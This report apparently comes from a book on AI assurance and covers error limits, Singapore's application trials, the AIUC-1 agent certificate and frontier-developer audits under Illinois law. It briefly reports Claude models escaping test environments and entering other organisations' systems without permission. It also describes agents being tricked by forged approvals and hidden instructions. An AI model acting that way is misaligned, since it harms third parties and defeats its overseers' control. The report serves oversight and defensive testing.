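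Suppose the school tests its assistant on 400 past essays and finds 16 wrong grades, or 4 per cent. Pupils still learning the language wrote 40 of the essays, and 6 of those grades are wrong, or 15 per cent. For the other 360 essays, the error rate is under 3 per cent. A teacher might tolerate these error rates in weekly practice essays, where a pupil can question the grade the next day, but they would be hard to defend in an exam that decides who goes to university. One error limit could not suit both uses, and a committee writing for schools, banks and border guards has little hope of setting a limit for each use.

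A standard can still require the provider to set an error limit and justify it. Forster and colleagues worked with the certification company CertX to develop a scheme based on this principle. An applicant has to choose performance metrics for each main task, state the results it expects and justify its choice. Forster and colleagues also identified 95 technical methods for testing properties such as reliability and transparency. Under the Act, the intended purpose would supply the missing context, since a provider that names a final history exam in its intended purpose has to justify its error limit for that exam.

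Someone independent needs to check the limit, as with the pass marks that companies set under ISO/IEC 42001. In the scheme from Forster and colleagues, a certifier does this. Under the Act, the provider of a grading system assesses the system itself, and the first outsider to read the provider's reasoning may be an official investigating a complaint. The Forster scheme did not yet cover fairness, which its developers planned to add later, so it would not have dealt with the most worrying result in the school's test.

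The school could make up for some of this itself. Before running the test, it could ask outside examiners and some parents to agree on the highest error rate they would accept for any group of pupils. The school would then find it much harder to decide, after seeing the 15 per cent, that it was acceptable.

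## Testing deployed applications: Singapore's trials and the AIUC-1 certificate

A school that tries its chat assistant on past essays is testing an application, which is a model and everything people have built around it. Most published test scores describe only the model. In 2025 Singapore paired organisations that use generative AI with specialist firms that tested their applications. The same year a San Francisco start-up launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, which are systems that act by using software tools. The Singapore trials gave each organisation information about its own application and set no pass mark. Vendors can show the AIUC-1 certificate to customers, who may use the product in very different ways.

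### How a good model becomes a bad application

Imagine a furniture shop that puts an agent on its website to handle refunds. The agent could go wrong in several ways that have little to do with the quality of its language model:

- **Instructions.** The shop tells the agent to be generous to unhappy customers, and some customers learn to sound unhappy.
- **Data.** The agent looks up the returns policy in a folder that still contains last year's version.
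- **Tools.** The payment tool accepts any amount, so a misplaced decimal point turns a refund of £45 into £4,500.
- **Filters.** A filter against abusive language blocks a customer who is quoting a rude delivery driver.
- **Users.** A customer pastes in a forged note from the manager approving the refund.

A better model might detect the forged note, but it can't detect that the folder contains the wrong policy. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the main report on the Singapore trials, attributes the difference between models and applications to context and complexity. A healthcare application may allow very little "hallucination" (invented statements), while a helpdesk for a company's own staff can allow more. Applications also connect the model to existing data and systems, any of which can fail.

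The company behind AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), takes the same view. Its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, says that testing the model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". According to AIUC, the system to assess can include the model version, instructions, data sources, memory, tools, passwords and permissions, spending limits, and the points at which a person must approve an action.

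Model tests are still useful. If a model often obeys forged notes, every shop that uses it will have trouble securing its agent, and one laboratory can discover this for all of them. Application tests cost more because someone has to repeat them for each application.

### Singapore's trials

The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. In February 2025 the two launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation reports that the participants came from Singapore and eight other places. According to TechNode Global, the applications came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare. The organisers published the pilot's lessons and 17 case studies on 29 May.

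Each application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model and be in use or being prepared for launch. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, and had to run technical tests on the application itself. A review of the company's procedures, of the kind that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, would not have qualified.

To test the furniture shop's agent, for example, the tester first has to decide which failures matter. The shop may not mind if the agent passes too many customers to a human, but it can't afford refunds for sofas that nobody bought. A hospital using the same model to summarise patients' notes would worry most about a summary that left out an allergy. A standard set of test questions wouldn't properly cover either failure.

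Next, the tester needs realistic data. The shop has thousands of old emails about refunds, but they contain names and addresses, and people write differently to a chatbot. A language model could generate thousands of artificial requests cheaply, but these would probably be tidier than real ones. Suppose the tester settles for 300 anonymised emails, rewritten as chats, and 200 difficult cases from the shop's refund staff.

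The agent makes the wrong decision in 40 of the 500 cases, or 8 per cent. To find out what to repair, the tester looks at the records of each step. In 25 cases the agent had retrieved the old returns policy. In ten it had the right policy but misread it, and in five it called the payment tool incorrectly. The shop can prevent most of the errors by deleting the file with the old policy. If it had seen only the final results, it might have paid for a more expensive model.

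Reading hundreds of conversations takes days, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge makes mistakes too. Suppose 100 of 2,000 replies are wrong. The judge catches 80 of them but also flags 95 of the 1,900 correct replies (5 per cent). It therefore reports 175 errors, a rate of almost 9 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent, and misses 20 wrong replies. Refund staff could correct the estimate by checking samples of both the replies the judge flagged and those it passed.

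Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) reports that the pilot's organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. One organiser said, "The technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust."

The pilot is better evidence about how to test applications than about how well they work. The sample of seventeen was small, and an organisation that suspected its application was poor had little reason to volunteer. The ground rules also did not require retesting after a change. A new returns policy or a new model could make the shop's 8 per cent figure obsolete within a week.

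IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the programme's aims as lowering barriers to adoption, informing testing standards and helping a market for assurance grow. IMDA and the foundation also wrote a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, the consultation version covered the risks of hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. This list suits chatbots well, but an agent can also take a wrong action without anyone attacking it, as the furniture shop's agent did when it misused the payment tool.

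Some testers want results that are easier to compare. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes an index that rates an application on a five-level scale for each quality that matters in its use. Some of the case studies behind the index came from work connected with the Singapore pilot. The shop could demand the second-highest level for correct refunds and accept a middling one for politeness. A manager would learn more from such a scale than from a pass, although someone still has to decide which level is good enough.

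### How AIUC-1 works

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six domains. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the domains from the point of view of Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard. The questions in the table apply these domains to the refund agent.

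| Domain | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Can one customer get the agent to reveal another's address? |
| Security | Does a forged note from the manager work? |
| Safety | Does the agent give harmful or offensive replies, and does a person review the ones it flags? |
| Reliability | Does it invent a returns policy, or use a tool without permission? |
| Accountability | Who approved the agent, and what will the company do if it fails? |
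| Society | Could someone use it to help with a cyberattack? |

The vendor first defines which agents the assessment will cover. The rest usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman:

1. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC works with the vendor to close them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic scenarios, such as attempts to extract data or trigger unsafe actions.
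4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board shows how the controls apply to an agent handling a refund. The agent may use only approved tools, with limits on how often it can use them or how much it can spend. The system logs each use, and a company can add human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, reach restricted data or take decisions outside its job, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require.

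Many models display their reasoning, but the steps they display may not be the ones they used. AIUC's submission therefore sensibly advises auditors to rely on records of what the agent retrieved, which tools it called, whose permissions it used and what happened next.

The certificate lasts a year, and the vendor must undergo technical tests every quarter. AIUC's founders gave further details in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a late 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host, Nathan Labenz, had invested in the company. They agreed that the vendor's yearly fee was broadly in the range of five to six figures. They also said that agents sometimes fail up to 25 per cent of attacks of a certain kind in the first round of tests, and that those rates often fall by 90 per cent after the vendor adds safeguards.

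That is a large improvement, but the agent could still fail 2.5 per cent of the time. If each attempt has an independent 2.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of getting through at least once in 28 tries, and a 92 per cent chance in 100. Attackers also learn from their failures. Labenz cited research in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they faced, including defences that had stopped a fixed list of attacks. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, replied that the company adds new attacks each quarter, and that when to stop testing is a judgement that depends on how much assurance the market will pay for.

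### What UiPath's certificate covers

UiPath sells software that automates office work, such as processing invoices. According to its announcement, *AIUC-1 certification*, testers put three products through more than 2,000 scenarios: Agents, Autopilot, and IXP, which extracts information from documents. The announcement lists five main risks: hallucination, misuse of tools, data leaks, manipulation by hidden instructions, and inappropriate content.

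Two thousand tests divided evenly among five dangers would come to 400 each. By the 3/*n* rule used for driverless cars, 400 tests without a failure would show that the true failure rate was below about one in 130, and only for scenarios like those tested. UiPath does not give the number of failures. Other vendors also advertise their totals. KPMG's internal agent, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 tests (KPMG (2026)), and a report on the voice company ElevenLabs mentions more than 5,000 simulations. Without the failure rates and the types of attack, a buyer can't tell which product did best.

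UiPath says its customers use agents to process financial transactions, handle patient data and make purchases. A hospital that connects an agent to its patient records adds its own instructions, permissions and staff. The certificate gives the hospital useful evidence that UiPath's safeguards withstood certain attacks, but it cannot show that the hospital has given the agent access to the right records, or that a nurse will notice when the agent picks the wrong patient.

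Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to submit. A vendor with a well-behaved helpdesk agent and a riskier one that moves money could certify only the first. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also warns that vendors can meet some requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

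A vendor that updates its agent every week will release about 13 versions between quarterly tests, and the testers may see only one. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends reassessing the affected parts of a system after any material change, such as a new model version, new instructions, new tools, wider permissions or a new group of customers. This is a better rule than testing on a fixed schedule. A buyer could write it into the contract by requiring the vendor to report such changes and share the results of new tests.

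### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. For ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations write the standard, audit the companies and accredit the certifiers. Zeltser considers AIUC's concentration of roles the most serious question about AIUC-1 and cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that it creates conflicts of interest at every step.

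AIUC has another conflict of interest because it helps vendors to close gaps and then tests the repairs. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 have to avoid this conflict. AIUC's help probably makes agents safer, particularly at small companies. Its smallest customer had only two or three employees when they began working together and needed a good deal of help. But AIUC would have to be unusually disciplined to fail a safeguard it had just recommended.

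An outside auditor provides some protection because AIUC does not decide alone whether a vendor conforms. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February, Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation in November, and BSI also offers the certification. Having several auditors makes the scheme less dependent on any one firm, but it also gives vendors a choice, which could create the same pressure for quick audits as with SOC 2 reports. The auditors still rely on AIUC for the technical tests and for permission to audit.

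Certified vendors also help write the requirements. UiPath and Intercom, which sells a customer service agent, both call themselves founding technical contributors to AIUC-1. The software company Fieldguide has a certified agent and a platform that supports AIUC-1 audits, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Industry experts sit on most standards committees, and excluding vendors would be a mistake because they know a lot about how agents fail. AIUC also consults more than 250 security leaders from large companies, many of which buy agents and would suffer from a lax standard. AIUC could still reassure outsiders by giving the final decision on the standard to a body it doesn't control.

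In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The review combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Combining them makes sense because SOC 2 does not cover the risks specific to agents.

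The AICPA also has experience disciplining auditors, which AIUC lacks, though the AICPA's alert in May showed that SOC 2 has problems too. The AICPA's involvement will help most if accountants' reviewers also check whether AIUC-1 audits are thorough. Its involvement alone does not separate AIUC's testing from AIUC's insurance business.

### Whether insurance keeps the certifier honest

Labenz compared AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and gave high ratings to many bonds that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The founders replied that the agencies lost only their reputation when they were wrong, whereas AIUC would lose money. They planned to make AIUC a "managing general agent", a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, who would pay it according to the profit on those policies. If claims were high, AIUC would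 earn little or nothing, and the insurers might stop working with it.

There is historical precedent for the founders' view. Fire insurers have good reason to find out what causes the fires they pay for. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, set rules for safer buildings and inspected houses. Insurers later funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products and became UL, the publisher of the safety standard for driverless cars.

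Insurance gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully only if the vendor buys a policy, the policy covers the harm, and the victim notices the harm and makes a claim. Not every certified vendor will buy a policy. If the refund agent wrongly refuses 500 customers £20 each, most will probably give up without making a claim. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that companies often write off small losses from AI, so insurers may never hear of them.

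AIUC also would not pay the claims itself. Dattani said it prefers to leave this to established insurers with large reserves. After a bad year, AIUC would lose income from insurance but could keep the certification fees it had already collected. How strong its incentive is therefore depends on how much it earns from each business. If most of its income came from certificates, it would resemble a rating agency more than its founders suggest.

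The incentive is even less reliable when agents share a model. Suppose AIUC's partners insure 100 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. If the agents fail independently, the chance of five or more losses is about 0.3 per cent. If they all run on one model and fail together, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million. The average loss is $1 million a year in both cases, but in the second, AIUC could certify badly for decades and collect its commission every year before anyone found out. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC urges banks to monitor this kind of shared dependence.

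Kvist acknowledged that nobody yet knows how the largest losses from AI will be distributed. Insurers lack past claims to base prices on, so AIUC wants them to use its test results. An insurer can use the tests to see how often an agent leaks data under attack, and estimate the cost of a leak from earlier court cases. This method is a reasonable start, but it doesn't show how often real attackers will try.

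The first policy backed by AIUC-1 went to ElevenLabs. It covers voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. This gives the insurer a financial stake in how the agents perform in settings that the certification tests may not have covered, such as a bank's telephone line. A customer would still need to check the policy's limits and exclusions, and whether it pays the customer or ElevenLabs.

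Demand for such policies may grow because ordinary cover is shrinking. Recamara (2026) reports in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A vendor that loses its ordinary cover has a stronger reason to seek an AIUC-1 certificate. This could improve safety, but it also makes refusing a certificate more expensive for AIUC, because it could lose both a fee and a policy.

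There seem to be no public figures on insurance claims involving certified agents, or on whether these agents cause fewer incidents than uncertified ones. The argument that insured losses will discipline AIUC is therefore plausible but untested. AIUC could help test it by publishing how many agents it has refused, how many failed a quarterly test and what incidents followed certification. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC asks financial institutions to classify their incidents and near misses in a common format. It could use the same format for incidents involving the agents it certifies.

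### Testing for a deployer and certifying for a buyer

The Singapore trials and AIUC-1 both test applications, but for different readers.

| | Singapore's trials | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | One organisation's application | The agents that the vendor puts in scope |
| How context enters | The tester chooses risks that matter in that use | The buyer compares the report with its own use |
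| Evidence | Technical tests | Technical tests, documents and settings |
| Result | Findings, with no pass mark | A certificate and a report |
| After a change | No requirement to retest | Tests every quarter and a new certificate every year |

A deployer in Singapore's trials has little reason to want a flattering result, because it will have to deal with the application's faults. The findings are hard for anyone else to use, since another hospital, for example, would have different records and staff. AIUC-1 saves effort by letting hundreds of buyers rely on one assessment, but that assessment is weaker evidence for buyers whose use differs more from what was tested. Certified vendors can display the mark in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

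Kvist accepts that a hospital and a retailer will tolerate different risks. He said much of the standard is about disclosure for this reason, and each buyer can decide whether the results are acceptable. The submission to the Financial Stability Board likewise leaves the decision to the institution that uses the agent. This is the right division of responsibility, but it works only for buyers who read the report. A purchasing department that checks only for the certificate applies the same test whether it is buying for a hospital or a retailer.

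AIUC has been experimenting with certificates for a single deployment, where it would test a bank's voice agent with that bank's own policies and customers. This would be much closer to a Singapore trial, and Kvist called it the highest level of assurance a buyer can get. It would also cost more, and vendors will probably pay for it only when a large contract depends on it.

A smaller buyer can do part of the work itself. If the furniture shop bought a certified agent, it could use the vendor's report to check the defences against forged notes and stolen data, because it has no staff to test them. It could then run the 200 difficult cases from its refund staff through the agent, using its own returns policy and connecting its payment tool to a dummy account. It should keep those cases secret from the vendor and run them again whenever the agent, the policy or the payment tool changes.

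## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law making Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. These companies, known as frontier developers, supply the models inside many applications, including agents like the furniture shop's. An audit usually covers the company and its promises more than any single model. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its safety framework, which is its published plan for finding and controlling dangerous abilities in its models, and sometimes whether its controls are good enough.

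### Why auditors examine the company

A general-purpose model has no single permitted use or operational design domain on which an auditor could base tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings, and hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know.

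Auditors also lack an agreed definition of a safe model. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, but their closest equivalent to accounting rules is the developer's own framework. The framework is public and can be quite specific, and the company has little basis for calling it unfair because the company wrote it.

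There is a better reason to look at the whole company. In January 2026 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argued that an auditor can be right about one model and still wrong about the risks its developer creates. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the public chatbot, while staff use an internal version with wider permissions.
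- The developer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit, so the model is the same but the product behaves differently.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps.
- The public service is secure, but the computers that store the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are not. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters.

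At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Other failures have happened during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. A certificate for the finished product would not have covered these testing incidents, because the fault lay in how the companies ran their tests.

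The case for auditing the company is therefore strong, though as with ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor may settle for inspecting its procedures.

### Three possible findings

Suppose a developer makes a promise about biological weapons in its framework. Before releasing a model, the developer will ask people with no scientific training to plan the production of a dangerous virus, half of them with the model's help. If the average score of those with help is more than 20 points out of 100 higher than that of the others, the developer will add a filter. The developer runs the test, finds a difference of 12 points and releases the model without the filter.

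An auditor who checks only for compliance sees from the test records that the test took place and the score rose by 12 points. The framework did not call for a filter, so the auditor concludes that the developer kept its promise.

To judge whether the framework is adequate, the auditor has to ask why the limit is 20 points and why the test used only beginners, since the model might help a trained biologist much more. Answering these questions requires scientific expertise and some standard other than the framework itself.

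Judging whether the model is safe in use is even harder, because the developer's records contain little about how customers use it. A drug company, for example, might connect it to laboratory software and give 300 employees access, and one of them might lose a password. Whether anyone could certify a general-purpose model as safe across all such uses, with a safety case or by testing its abilities, is a separate problem.

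A developer can pass on compliance but fail on adequacy, as this one may have. Customers may still take the result to mean the model is safe, much as people misread New York's bias audits.

### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act does not require an audit of a bank that builds a loan adviser on someone else's model, or of a start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue.

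Computing power is a practical threshold because it is easy to count, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models with the same number of operations. A very capable model that stayed under the limit would fall outside the law's definition, so its developer would not have to include it in the framework.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves,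 one at a time, would not meet this definition.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover a wider range of risks, in four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They checked these categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that the categories covered every incident that involved a frontier system and very significant harm.

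From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer in Illinois must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects the weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law leaves the content of these policies to the developer. For example, it requires thresholds for dangerous abilities but lets the developer choose them.

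The auditor must then report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the law, whose requirements include following the framework, publishing a report on each new model and making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

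This assessment of controls covers somewhat more than compliance. For example, an auditor could report that nobody on the safety team was senior enough to delay a release. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether a limit of 20 points is too high. A developer that promised "appropriate testing" would pass more easily than one that promised a particular test on a particular date. Since a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

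The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published in redacted form. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking, which are sensible precautions for documents that could help someone steal a model. But the law does not specifically mention interviews with staff or direct access to the models, so auditors may have to argue that they need them. An auditor who cannot rerun a reported test or talk to the people who ran it has to rely heavily on the developer's account.

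The law's two main rules on independence are that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", though none yet exist for this kind of audit.

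The law lets the developer choose its auditor. It does not require auditors to be accredited, developers to change auditors after some years, or auditors to wait before going to work for a client. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer could audit that developer.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and the law gives them no clear right to see the rest, which is a serious weakness. The public doesn't need to know how to get past a biological weapons filter, but some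 official should be able to check that the developer didn't remove information just because it was embarrassing.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company big enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The published report will therefore probably influence developers more than the fine does, which makes the report's redactions even more important.

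### California, New York, the White House and the EU

Illinois based much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the yearly independent audit as a notable difference, since neither California nor New York requires one. Both states do require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

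*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Its success depends largely on whether the government has staff who can verify those claims, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

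The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino, it asks developers for four layers of control:

1. controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
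3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

This structure is sensible and familiar from banking. It is also better to ask whether controls work than whether a company followed its own document. But the accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

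Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise but have audits of very different quality. The objection is correct, although Desai runs the audit firm Schellman, which would probably benefit from stricter auditor qualifications.

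Each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies write the standards themselves, and the order of the dates is odd because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards that the auditor will check.

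The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Companies that sign the chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

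The exception for developers who search for an evaluator and fail to find one is understandable while evaluators are scarce, though a developer in a hurry might not search very hard. The code also requires developers to send the European Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. Public officials therefore judge adequacy, whereas in Illinois a private auditor answers a narrower question.

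| Scheme | Has the developer followed its framework? | Is the framework adequate? | Is the model safe in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor reports every year | Partly, through the assessment of internal controls | No finding |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | The developer reports, and the state can challenge it | No independent finding | No finding |
| White House accord | An auditor assesses whether the controls work | Depends on the scope the company agrees with its auditor | No finding |
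| EU code of practice | The AI Office can examine this | The AI Office can examine this | Outside tests of the model's risks, but no finding about a particular use |

An Illinois developer could avoid a second audit if the federal government began requiring independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The Illinois law allows a company to comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires such audits and that the state has recognised. A voluntary accord with no rules on who may audit would probably not qualify.

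### How much an auditor can know

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this difference visible. In the same month as the proposal, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). AVERI promotes independent audits of frontier developers.

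| Level | Access and evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited access, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A fuller view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
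| 3 | Closer examination of more systems, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Greater confidence about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough independent evidence to detect a company that is trying to mislead | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes the term "treaty-grade" for the top level. A government might want that much certainty before agreeing to limit its own AI development in return for limits abroad.

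At the higher levels, auditors would examine computing hardware as well as documents. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips but has records of what only 80,000 of them did last month. The other 20,000 may have been idle or broken, or they may have trained an undisclosed model. An auditor who read only the framework and test reports would not know about this gap. Auditors would also interview staff, who may mention undocumented shortcuts.

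Most outside assessments fall below even Level 1. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. Developers arranged deeper access under confidential contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The assessments focused on what models could do, and much less on safeguards or how the company made decisions.

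One of the first audits to reach Level 1, in their view, was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was judging Anthropic's reasoning about risk, which is closer to reviewing a safety case than to running a benchmark. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, has since questioned whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

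The levels are useful because an auditor who states one has to disclose how much of the information came from the client. An Illinois audit might reach Level 2 if auditors interpret "all materials reasonably necessary" broadly and developers cooperate. It could stay at Level 1 if developers provide only documents, in a locked room. The published report must describe the method and the kinds of information the auditor saw, so a careful reader should be able to tell which level the audit reached.

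Many of the people who designed the levels have an interest in more auditing. Staff of METR and of the company behind AIUC-1, which also funds AVERI, helped write the paper. According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some from employees of leading AI companies. Someone who does not sell audits should therefore consider a developer's complaint that Level 2 costs too much, although these interests do not make the proposal wrong.

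### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluters there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

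- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other engineers went back to some plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing convenient numbers. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

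The experiment tested the changes largely as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the central fund, because auditors who expect their work to be checked have good reason to be careful.

The same basic problem applies to AI audits. The Illinois rule against paying for a favourable result would not remove it, because an auditor who reports serious deviations in 2028 can still lose the contract in 2029. There are only a handful of large developers, so losing one client could cost a specialist firm much of its income, whereas a factory auditor in Gujarat could look for another factory to audit.

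Other parts carry over less well. An engineer can check an auditor's number by putting a probe in a chimney, but no instrument can measure whether a developer "substantially complied" with a promise of appropriate testing, and two honest auditors might disagree. A second team could still recheck the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the test on beginners happened and whether the score rose by 12 points. Specific frameworks would make rechecking much easier.

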